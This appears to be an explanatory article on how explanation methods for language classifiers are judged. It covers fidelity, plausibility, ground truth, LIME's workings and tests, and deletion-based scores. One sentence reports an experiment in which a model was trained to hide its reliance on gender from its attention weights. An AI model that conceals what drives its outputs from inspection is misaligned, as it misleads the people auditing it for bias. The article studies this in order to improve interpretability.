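# How explanations of language-processing models are judged: fidelity, comprehensibility and comparison with ground truth

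## What an explanation is and three ways to judge one

A language-processing model takes text as input and returns an output such as a translation, an answer or a label. Most such models today are neural networks, which compute the output through long chains of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers called weights. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the model marked one complaint as urgent and the next as routine. An explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model gave that output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) required the account to be in terms a person can understand, a condition that many later writers adopted. They added that many systems need no explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postcode is one example, because its mistakes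 do little harm and the problem is well studied. People want explanations when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP) alone. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that two methods can give conflicting accounts of the same output, so researchers need ways to judge them. They use three: they test whether an explanation reflects what the model does (fidelity), test whether people can understand and use it (comprehensibility), or compare it with an answer they already have (ground truth).

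### One review, four explanations

The easiest model to explain is a text classifier, which picks a label for a text from a fixed list. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the classifier gives a probability of 0.82 to positive and 0.18 to negative, but the correct label is negative. The explanations of this mistake that follow, and the numbers in them, are invented for illustration.

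A feature attribution gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. Here it might give "handsome" +0.35, "drama" +0.20, "suspense" +0.05, "but" −0.03 and "unfulfilling" −0.15, where a plus sign means the word pushed the classifier towards positive. Software usually shows these scores as coloured highlighting over the text.

A rationale is a set of words or passages picked out as the reason for a label. Each word is either in the rationale, like "handsome" and "drama", or out of it, like the other three words. Rationales can come from explanation methods or from people, and much of the difficulty with ground truth comes from comparing the two.

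A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, so that a person can read the simple one as the explanation. For this review it could be a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅,

where each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if someone has deleted it. With a starting value w₀ of 0.40 and the five scores above as the other weights, the sum for the full review is 0.82, the same as the classifier's probability for positive. Without "handsome" it falls to 0.47, and the surrogate's label changes to negative. LIME, the 2016 method against which researchers have measured many later ones, builds a surrogate of this kind. Since the weights of the surrogate are also word scores, LIME belongs under both headings, and Dembinsky and colleagues use it as their example of how the kinds overlap.

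The last kind of explanation is a reason written in prose, such as "The reviewer praises the look of the film, and praise of that sort usually marks a favourable review." A separate text generator can write it. When a language model writes one for its own answer, it is called a self-explanation.

Some explanations instead show similar reviews from the training data or the smallest edit that would flip the label, but word scores dominated the early work on language. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covered 50 papers, of which 29 relied mainly on the importance of features (mostly words) and 8 on surrogates. According to Madsen and colleagues, prose explanations can use abstract ideas and are usually easier to follow than highlighted words, but they may reflect the model's behaviour less well.

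All four explanations of the review are local, meaning that they concern one output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example with a list of the words that most often push its output towards positive, or with a small decision tree that imitates the classifier on every review. Danilevsky and colleagues counted 46 papers with local explanations and 4 with global ones. The imbalance arises partly because they surveyed only work that justifies predictions.

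Methods also differ in when they produce an explanation. A post-hoc method explains a prediction after the model has made it, and can often do so without looking inside the model. A built-in explanation is produced by the prediction process itself. In a decision tree, for example, the branches that determine the prediction also explain it. Attention weights, the numbers that set how heavily a neural network draws on each word as it combines them, are a more doubtful example. Many researchers treated these weights as ready-made explanations, but others then found reasons to doubt that they show what drives the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

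### True of the model, readable, convincing

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Many researchers call this faithfulness, and some use "fidelity" more narrowly, for the rate at which a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use the narrow sense and warn against inferring too much from this agreement. The weighted sum above returns 0.82, as the classifier does, but two models can compute the same number in different ways. Agreement on outputs is therefore evidence of fidelity in the broad sense, but not proof.

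Comprehensibility is how well the intended readers can understand and use an explanation. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) lists some ways to rate it: the size of the explanation, how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, and how easy its parts are to grasp. The rating depends on the reader, since a doctor can use an explanation full of medical terms that a patient would not understand.

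Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. It can differ from comprehensibility, as the film review shows, though some writers treat it as part of comprehensibility.

Suppose that most reviews containing the word "drama" in the classifier's training data happened to be favourable, and that this word alone made the classifier label the review positive. The prose reason about the look of the film would then be false of the model, though most readers would accept it. An explanation that highlights only "drama" would be true and easy to read, but it would look like a malfunction. A printout of all the classifier's weights would also be true, but no one could read it. Lyu and colleagues describe such a copy of the weights as one extreme, with perfect fidelity and no plausibility. At the other extreme, one could ask people which words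 would decide the matter for them and present their answer as the explanation of the model. They would find it entirely convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

A reader also cannot tell from an odd-looking explanation whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. If a method highlights "drama", the classifier may really depend on that word, or it may depend on "handsome" and the method is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people's opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of fidelity. People cannot tell whether an explanation is true of the model, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation.

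A convincing but false explanation does the most harm when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who checked the attention weights would have concluded that the model did not have that bias. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the gap between plausibility and fidelity is wider in language models than in earlier systems, because the models are much larger and their workings harder to trace. They base this argument on how the models are built and do not measure the gap.

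Comprehensiveness sounds like comprehensibility, but it measures fidelity, not whether a person can understand the explanation. It is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency, also a fidelity score, is how far the probability falls when only those words remain.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers use "ground truth" for two kinds of reference answer, and a good score means something different with each.

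Human-marked ground truth consists of the passages people pick out as the reason for a label. Most people would mark "unfulfilling", perhaps with "but", as the reason the example review is negative. A researcher then measures how much a method's highlighting overlaps with the human marks. This overlap measures plausibility, meaning how well the explanation agrees with human reasons. Nauta and colleagues class this comparison as a test of "coherence", their term for agreement with what people already know and believe, and treat it separately from correctness.

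For the misclassified review, a method that highlights "handsome" and "drama" scores zero against the human marking, even if those two words led the classifier to its wrong answer. A method that highlights "unfulfilling" scores well and hides the error. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-provided answers in fidelity tests because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the human answer reflects what the model ought to have done. Danilevsky and colleagues note the practical difficulty that one label can have several valid explanations, which is why careful researchers use more than one annotator and report how much they agree.

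Known-mechanism ground truth is a cue that the model is known to use. Sometimes the researcher picks a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, and checks whether the explanation method recovers the cues it visibly uses. More often the researcher plants a cue in the training data. For example, one could label film reviews at random and then insert a nonsense word into every review labelled positive. Only that word then predicts the label, so a classifier that gets nearly all new reviews of this kind right must be using it, and a method with high fidelity should highlight it. This comparison tests whether the explanation is true of the model. It works only if the classifier has learned the cue, so Nauta and colleagues ask researchers to report the classifier's accuracy.

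Tests described as comparisons with ground truth can measure different properties. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations without human judges and sorted the scores into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground-truth dataset, either annotated or artificial. They list this group under both plausibility and fidelity, so a reader who learns only that a method "matched the ground truth" does not know which of the two its developers tested.

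### Who does the judging, and how often

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by the people and the task involved, in three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation in front of real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.
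- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people at all. It relies on a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of words in the explanation.

They regard the stand-ins as most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of explanation is understandable. Tests at the same level can measure either fidelity or comprehensibility. For example, counting the words in an explanation concerns comprehensibility, while deleting words from the input and measuring the change in the model's probability concerns fidelity, and neither test needs people. Having people predict the model's output can bear on both. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to test fidelity because participants predict what the model will do and don't give an opinion of the explanation.

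In practice, many researchers did none of this. Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles of papers from four major language-processing conferences between 2013 and 2019, found 107 that used words such as "explainability", and kept the 50 that aimed to show how a model reaches its result. Of those 50, 32 had no standardized evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of how well a few examples matched human intuition. The informal group includes papers that compared their explanations with those of another method, often LIME. Twelve papers compared explanations with ground truth, and 9 used human evaluation, with panels of one to 25 people. The numbers add up to more than 50 because some papers used more than one technique. The count has no category for fidelity, though Danilevsky and colleagues discuss tests of attention weights separately. They also note that many researchers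 do not state which quality they are evaluating, and they conclude by asking the field to pay more attention to fidelity.

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods for images, tables and text between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33 percent of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence and 22 percent included a user study. Since the periods overlap, the difference between this 33 percent and the 64 percent in the 2020 language survey is probably due more to the choice of conferences and to definitions than to progress.

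More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. About 56 percent of the papers claimed to test fidelity and 11 percent claimed a user study. For papers at the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, the shares were 55 and 20 percent. The study counted these claims without checking how well the work was done. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their own projects, and 44 percent said they had not known how to check the quality of the explanations.

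## How LIME works and how its authors tested it in 2016

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the work, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). The 2016 tests were more thorough than most of those covered in surveys of the field. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against classifiers whose reasons they could read, and then gave its explanations to people.

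### From deleted words to coefficients

LIME describes how the classifier behaves on texts close to the one whose classification it explains, where a simple rule is more likely to be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues call accuracy on these nearby texts "local fidelity", and they warn that a word can matter for one text without having much effect on the classifier's results in general.

LIME starts with a text x that contains d different words and makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the released software does this. For each copy, the software draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and deletes every occurrence of s randomly chosen words. It records each copy z as a list z′ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word that remains.

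LIME then runs the classifier f on each copy and stores the probability f(z) that it gives to the label in question. Copies close to the original should count for more, so each one gets a weight from a formula called the kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, D is the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros, which equals 1 − √(1 − s/d) when s of the d words are missing. The weight therefore depends on how many words are missing, not which ones. The software uses 2ν² in place of σ² and sets ν to 0.25 by default.

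The last step fits the surrogate model, a weighted sum g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise the loss

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the copies. At most K of the words may have a coefficient other than zero, because a reader can't take in hundreds of them. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the coefficients of less useful words to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K words again by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the explanation.

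The three-word review "not bad acting" is short enough to work through by hand. This example uses each of its eight possible versions once instead of a random sample. The classifier's probabilities for the positive label are invented, the weights come from the kernel at ν = 0.25, and the last column gives the values of the finished surrogate with K = 2.

| Version of the text | Weight | Classifier | Surrogate |
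|---|---|---|---|
| not bad acting | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| not bad | 0.764 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| not acting | 0.764 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| bad acting | 0.764 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| not | 0.240 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| bad | 0.240 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| acting | 0.240 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| (empty) | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Lasso keeps "not" and "bad" and drops "acting". The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives three equations:

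4.010 w₀ + 2.767 w_not + 2.767 w_bad = 2.076

2.767 w₀ + 2.767 w_not + 1.764 w_bad = 1.832

2.767 w₀ + 1.764 w_not + 2.767 w_bad = 1.481

Here 4.010 is the sum of all the weights, 2.767 is the sum for the versions that contain "not" and also for those that contain "bad", and 1.764 is the sum for the versions that contain both. Each right-hand side is a sum of weight times probability, which covers all versions in the first equation, those with "not" in the second and those with "bad" in the third. The solution is w₀ = 0.08, w_not = 0.49 and w_bad = 0.14, so LIME would highlight both words as reasons for the positive label, "not" more strongly.

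The positive score for "bad" makes sense in this review because deleting the word breaks up the favourable phrase "not bad" and lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.45. The score does not carry over to other reviews, since the same classifier gives "bad acting" only 0.10. The surrogate also fits poorly in places because a weighted sum cannot express that "not" reverses "bad". For "acting" on its own, it gives 0.08 where the classifier gives 0.60.

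### Recovering the words that a transparent classifier uses

To test fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier that were simple enough to read. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. Sparse logistic regression adds up a weight for each word in the review, with most weights at zero, and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree classifies a review through a series of checks for whether particular words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues limited both classifiers to at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words each prediction used and had a known-mechanism ground truth for every review.

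They then had LIME and three comparison methods name up to ten words for each test review:

- The random method picks ten words by chance.
- The greedy method deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted label, then the next, until the label changes or ten words are gone.
- The Parzen method fits a smooth approximation to the classifier over the whole dataset and picks the ten words to which the approximated probability is most sensitive.

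The score was recall, the share of the words the classifier truly used that the method named. The averages, in percent, were:

| Method | Books, logistic regression | Books, decision tree | DVDs, logistic regression | DVDs, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Greedy | 64.3 | 37.0 | 63.4 | 47.6 |
| Parzen | 72.8 | 78.9 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| LIME | 92.1 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 97.8 |

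The greedy method does much worse on decision trees because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. If a tree labels a review positive when it contains either "superb" or "moving", and the review contains both, deleting one of them has no effect. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its altered copies of the review lack both words.

These are strong results for LIME, but recall is a lenient score because it doesn't penalize extra words. If the classifier used four words, a list of ten that included all four would still score 100 percent. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the coefficients, so a method could name the right words but be wrong about whether each one counts for or against a class.

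The choice of classifiers also favoured LIME. Its surrogate is a weighted sum over the presence of a few words, and sparse logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, then converts it into a probability. Decision trees are harder to approximate with such a sum, but they too depend only on which of a few words are present.

Mardaoui and Garreau later worked out mathematically why LIME succeeds with such models. They showed that, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the settings. When the kernel is very wide, the value for word j is roughly proportional to

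E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k present],

where E is an average over the altered copies and the sum runs over the other words k. A word thus gets a high coefficient if the classifier's output is higher when that word survives than it typically is when some other word does.

One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. LIME gives these three words large positive coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. They ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a restaurant review with 35 different words, and the coefficients for the "food" model matched their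 theory. Their analysis leaves out LIME's selection of K words, and for linear models it assumes an infinitely wide kernel, although the prediction also held at the default width.

They also proved that if a model is the sum of two others, its LIME coefficients are approximately the sum of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so the good result for small trees extends to this fairly complex kind of model.

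### Why a neural network may be different

A neural network that processes text in order can treat "not good, just long" and "not long, just good" differently, although LIME represents both with the same list of ones and zeros. None of the classifiers in the 2016 text experiments could do this. Most of them received only the words of a review without their order, and the most complex, a random forest of 1,000 trees, received the average of numerical representations of the words, which also discards order.

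A network's decision may also depend on most of the words in a text, so a list of ten cannot be complete. The network may also combine words in ways that a sum cannot imitate, as in "not bad acting". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no linear explanation that is true of it. They suggest measuring how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on the altered copies and showing the user that figure. This would expose a bad fit like the one for "acting", but a good fit would only show that the outputs agree.

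The 2016 score cannot be calculated for a neural network, because nobody has a list of the words the network used. Later researchers addressed this problem by planting a known cue in the training data. The recall figures of 90 to 98 percent are good evidence that LIME works on classifiers that depend on a few separate words, but they give little indication of how well it works on a model that processes whole sentences.

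### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether the explanations are useful, at first with a program that simulated a user. They randomly marked a quarter of the words as "untrustworthy", as if a user knew that these words should not affect the label. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same when all untrustworthy words were deleted from the review. The simulated user was not told which predictions were trustworthy and had to judge from the explanation alone.

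With LIME or Parzen, the simulated user removed the untrustworthy words from the weighted sum and distrusted the prediction if the sum then favoured the other label. The score was F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. Across two datasets and four kinds of classifier, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100, Parzen between 81.7 and 94.3, the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1, and random choice between 14.2 and 14.8.

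The test applied a stricter rule to the two low scorers. They return a list of words without weights, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if even one word on the list was untrustworthy. Ten randomly chosen words are all trustworthy only about 6 percent of the time, so the user of random explanations distrusted nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison, and LIME's lead over it is smaller. On the random forest, the most complex of the four models, LIME scored 96.2 against Parzen's 94.3 for books and 96.1 against 94.2 for DVDs.

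Another simulation tested whether explanations could help a user choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10 percent of the reviews with one label and 20 percent of those with the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, it appeared equally often with both labels. They trained pairs of random forests until the two in a pair had validation accuracies within 0.1 percent of each other but test accuracies at least 5 percent apart. The simulated user saw explanations for a handful of reviews, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words.

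This required a way to choose which reviews to show. The paper's method, submodular pick, gives each word an importance equal to the square root of its summed absolute coefficients over all explanations. It then adds reviews one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from words not yet covered. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did, while Parzen did barely better than chance. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few reviews.

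### People choosing and repairing a classifier

For the experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used posts from two internet newsgroups and a classifier trained to tell "Christianity" from "Atheism". It was 94.0 percent accurate on held-out posts, but for poor reasons. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many such words from the data. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier got 57.3 percent of these pages right and the cleaned one 69.0 percent. The cleaned one was only 88.6 percent accurate on the newsgroup posts, so anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the worse model.

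The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw six posts with six highlighted words per classifier, side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four combinations of explanation method and way of picking posts was tested on 100 people. With LIME and submodular pick, 89 percent chose the better classifier, compared with 68 percent with the greedy method and randomly picked posts. The figures for the other two combinations were 75 and 80 percent.

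Most participants said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words. This worked because the better classifier did use more sensible words and LIME's explanations showed the difference. The same habit would mislead people if a method gave sensible-looking words for a bad classifier. No group saw the posts without highlighting, so the study compares explanation methods with each other but does not measure how much an explanation adds.

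In a further experiment, people repaired the worse classifier. Ten participants each looked at ten posts with ten highlighted words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, once per participant, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, who did the same. Another round produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, people removed about 200 words, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of them.

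Accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, though the paper shows this only in a graph. In a student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, Grassal (2018) puts the average gain at about 20 percent after three rounds. The participants had never seen the web pages, so they could not have chosen words to suit those pages. This is the most practical result in the paper, but it depends on a flaw that a layperson can spot, such as a header word in a text about religion.

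### How the settings change the explanation

For the tests on reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies per explanation and chose LIME's settings by cross-validation, which means trying different values on held-out data. By default, the software makes 5,000 copies and uses the same kernel width for every model, so a user who keeps the default settings is running a slightly different method from the one that scored above 90 percent.

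The number of copies matters because LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting. Zhang, Song and colleagues checked this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) by running LIME 100 times on the same document. Their classifier, a simple Naive Bayes model that treats each word as separate evidence, distinguished posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92 percent accuracy. For one post, LIME chose the same three words every time: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about Christianity and atheism, where they recorded six words per run, the selection could change between runs.

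Zhang and colleagues also object that many of the words LIME chose were uninformative, but the classifier may be at fault, as it apparently was with "Posting" in the 2016 study. Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence of a problem with LIME, because the classifier and the text have not changed. The experiment covers only a few documents and one simple kind of model, so it shows that LIME can be unstable on text, but not how often.

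More copies reduce the noise but take more computing time. In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large neural network for images. Mardaoui and Garreau give a formula for how many copies guarantee stable coefficients. The number grows with the ninth power of the number of different words and contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. This is too many copies for the guarantee to be of practical use, though the coefficients in their own experiments became stable with far fewer. A user can better judge stability by running LIME several times and comparing the results.

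Repeated runs do not show how the kernel width affects the explanation, since every run uses the same width. LIME chooses the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so the average copy loses about half its words. At the default width of 0.25, such a copy still has a weight of 0.50, so the "local" explanation also reflects texts that differ greatly from the original. At a width of 0.1, its weight is 0.01, and the explanation depends mostly on copies with only a few deletions.

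This can reverse an explanation. In "not bad acting", if all eight versions count equally, the coefficient of "bad" changes from +0.14 to −0.06, because the short fragments in which "bad" is simply a negative word now matter as much as the full phrase. In a real document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of eli5, a software library with its own version of LIME, also warns that changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse the explanation.

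Both coefficients for "bad" are right, because one describes the classifier's behaviour on near-complete copies of the review and the other describes its behaviour on fragments of every length. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in artificial data that had eight numerical features instead of words. At its default setting, LIME tended to pick features that mattered to the model overall. For one data point, it found the locally important features only after the researchers cut the sampling width to a tenth. A reader who sees only the highlighted words cannot tell whether they reflect the classifier's behaviour on near-complete copies or on fragments of every length.

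How LIME removes a word can also affect the explanation. Knab and colleagues note that an implementation can either delete the word or replace it with a placeholder such as "UNK", for "unknown". The two methods are equivalent for a classifier that ignores word order and has never seen the placeholder. A neural network, however, receives "not acting" in one case and "not UNK acting" in the other, and may respond differently to each. Both are also unlike the sentences it learned from, so part of a fall in probability may be due to the broken text rather than the loss of "bad".

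Deleting words has side effects even in simpler models. Many classifiers use TF-IDF values rescaled to a fixed total length for each text, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this change can be drastic when many words are deleted at once. The classifier's output for such a copy then reflects both the missing words and the larger values of the remaining ones, and LIME's coefficients mix the two effects.

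## Deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes

Researchers cannot calculate the recall score from the LIME experiments for a neural network, so they usually delete words and measure how the output changes. If an explanation method has found the words that matter, the probability of the predicted label should fall when those words are deleted and stay high when only those words remain.

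### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets in which people have also marked the passages that justify each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text x. If r is the set of highlighted words and x∖r is the text without them, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

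sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the highlighted words lowers the label's probability. It has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words leaves the probability near its original value. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a dull plot saved by superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "saved" and "superb", and another highlights "a" and "by".

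| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | saved, superb | a, by |
| Text without them | "a dull plot by acting": 0.25 | "dull plot saved superb acting": 0.88 |
| Text with only them | "saved superb": 0.86 | "a by": 0.52 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 |

An explanation can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a review calls a film "superb" in one sentence and "brilliant" in the next, an explanation that highlights only "superb" will have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "brilliant" keeps the probability high after "superb" is deleted. Either score can also be negative, which means that the model became more confident when given less of the text.

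Most methods give every word a score, so the tester has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the deletion for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the results:

average comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σ [m(x) − m(x∖r_k)], for k = 0 to 5.

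The sum includes k = 0, where no words have been deleted and the fall is zero, so five deletions give six terms. If the probability for a long review falls by 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 at the five steps, the average is 2.00/6, or 0.33. A method scores higher if it ranks the decisive words first, because their deletion then counts at every step.

DeYoung and colleagues scored LIME, attention weights and gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. They compared these with random rankings of the words, averaged over ten runs. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the lowest (best) sufficiency on six. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187 and its sufficiency 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows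 from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random rankings.

The test favours LIME because LIME's coefficients, like both scores, come from the model's outputs on texts with missing words. Gradient-based methods don't delete words, so they lack this advantage.

### Text unlike anything in training

Broken texts can distort deletion scores as well as LIME's coefficients. If the probability falls only because "a dull plot by acting" is a strange text, deleting almost any words would lower it, and a useless explanation could get a fairly good score. Researchers call these inputs "out-of-distribution", meaning that they fall outside the range of data the training examples came from.

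Accuracy can fall sharply just because the altered input is unfamiliar to the model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was 76.7 percent accurate on intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and most of the original drop was due to the unfamiliar input.

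Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. Hooker and colleagues object that one cannot tell whether the damage or the lost information lowered the accuracy. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because someone replaced the words and the prediction changed. They object instead that the size of the change depends on factors unrelated to what the model learned.

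Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a dictionary of positive and negative terms. To explain its prediction for "superb", a method replaces the word with a marker for a hidden word and compares the two outputs. The classifier never saw this marker while learning to judge sentiment, so its output for the marker depends largely on the random numbers training began with and on settings its designers chose. Readers expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat words as evidence, but every explanation of this classifier depends on the marker's output and so is partly random.

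Hase and colleagues then tested whether some ways of removing words do less harm than others. They trained ten copies each of two well-known language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on SNLI (inference between sentences) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random in five ways:

- cutting the words out and closing the gap
- putting the hidden-word marker in their place
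- replacing their numerical representations with zeros
- blocking the model's attention to them
- having another language model suggest substitutes and averaging the predictions over these.

Because the words were chosen at random in every case, differences in accuracy show how much each technique itself disturbs the model. Blocking attention and using the marker reduced accuracy least. Cutting words out, the usual procedure in LIME and ERASER, left RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate on film reviews than the best technique did. Using zeros was up to 10.5 points worse, and using substitutes, which one might expect to look most natural, was often more than 10 points worse.

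A change in training helped far more than any of these choices. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text, and the differences between the removal techniques almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points, ranging from no loss on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to 1.5 points on a set of medical trial reports, according to the paper's supplement.

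Explanations usually scored worse after the new training. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text had inflated the earlier scores, because a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with fragments unlike its training text. But training on fragments may also have led the model to use more of the available clues, which would make any single word matter less, so inflation may not explain the whole drop.

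Hase and colleagues also show that these scores are easy to optimise directly. One of their methods, random search, tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. When both were limited to about 1,000 runs of the model, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A search that makes small changes to a set and keeps the improvements did better still, and they recommend it for models trained on fragments. But a score that a search has maximised is no longer an independent check on that search's explanations.

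### Retraining after the deletion

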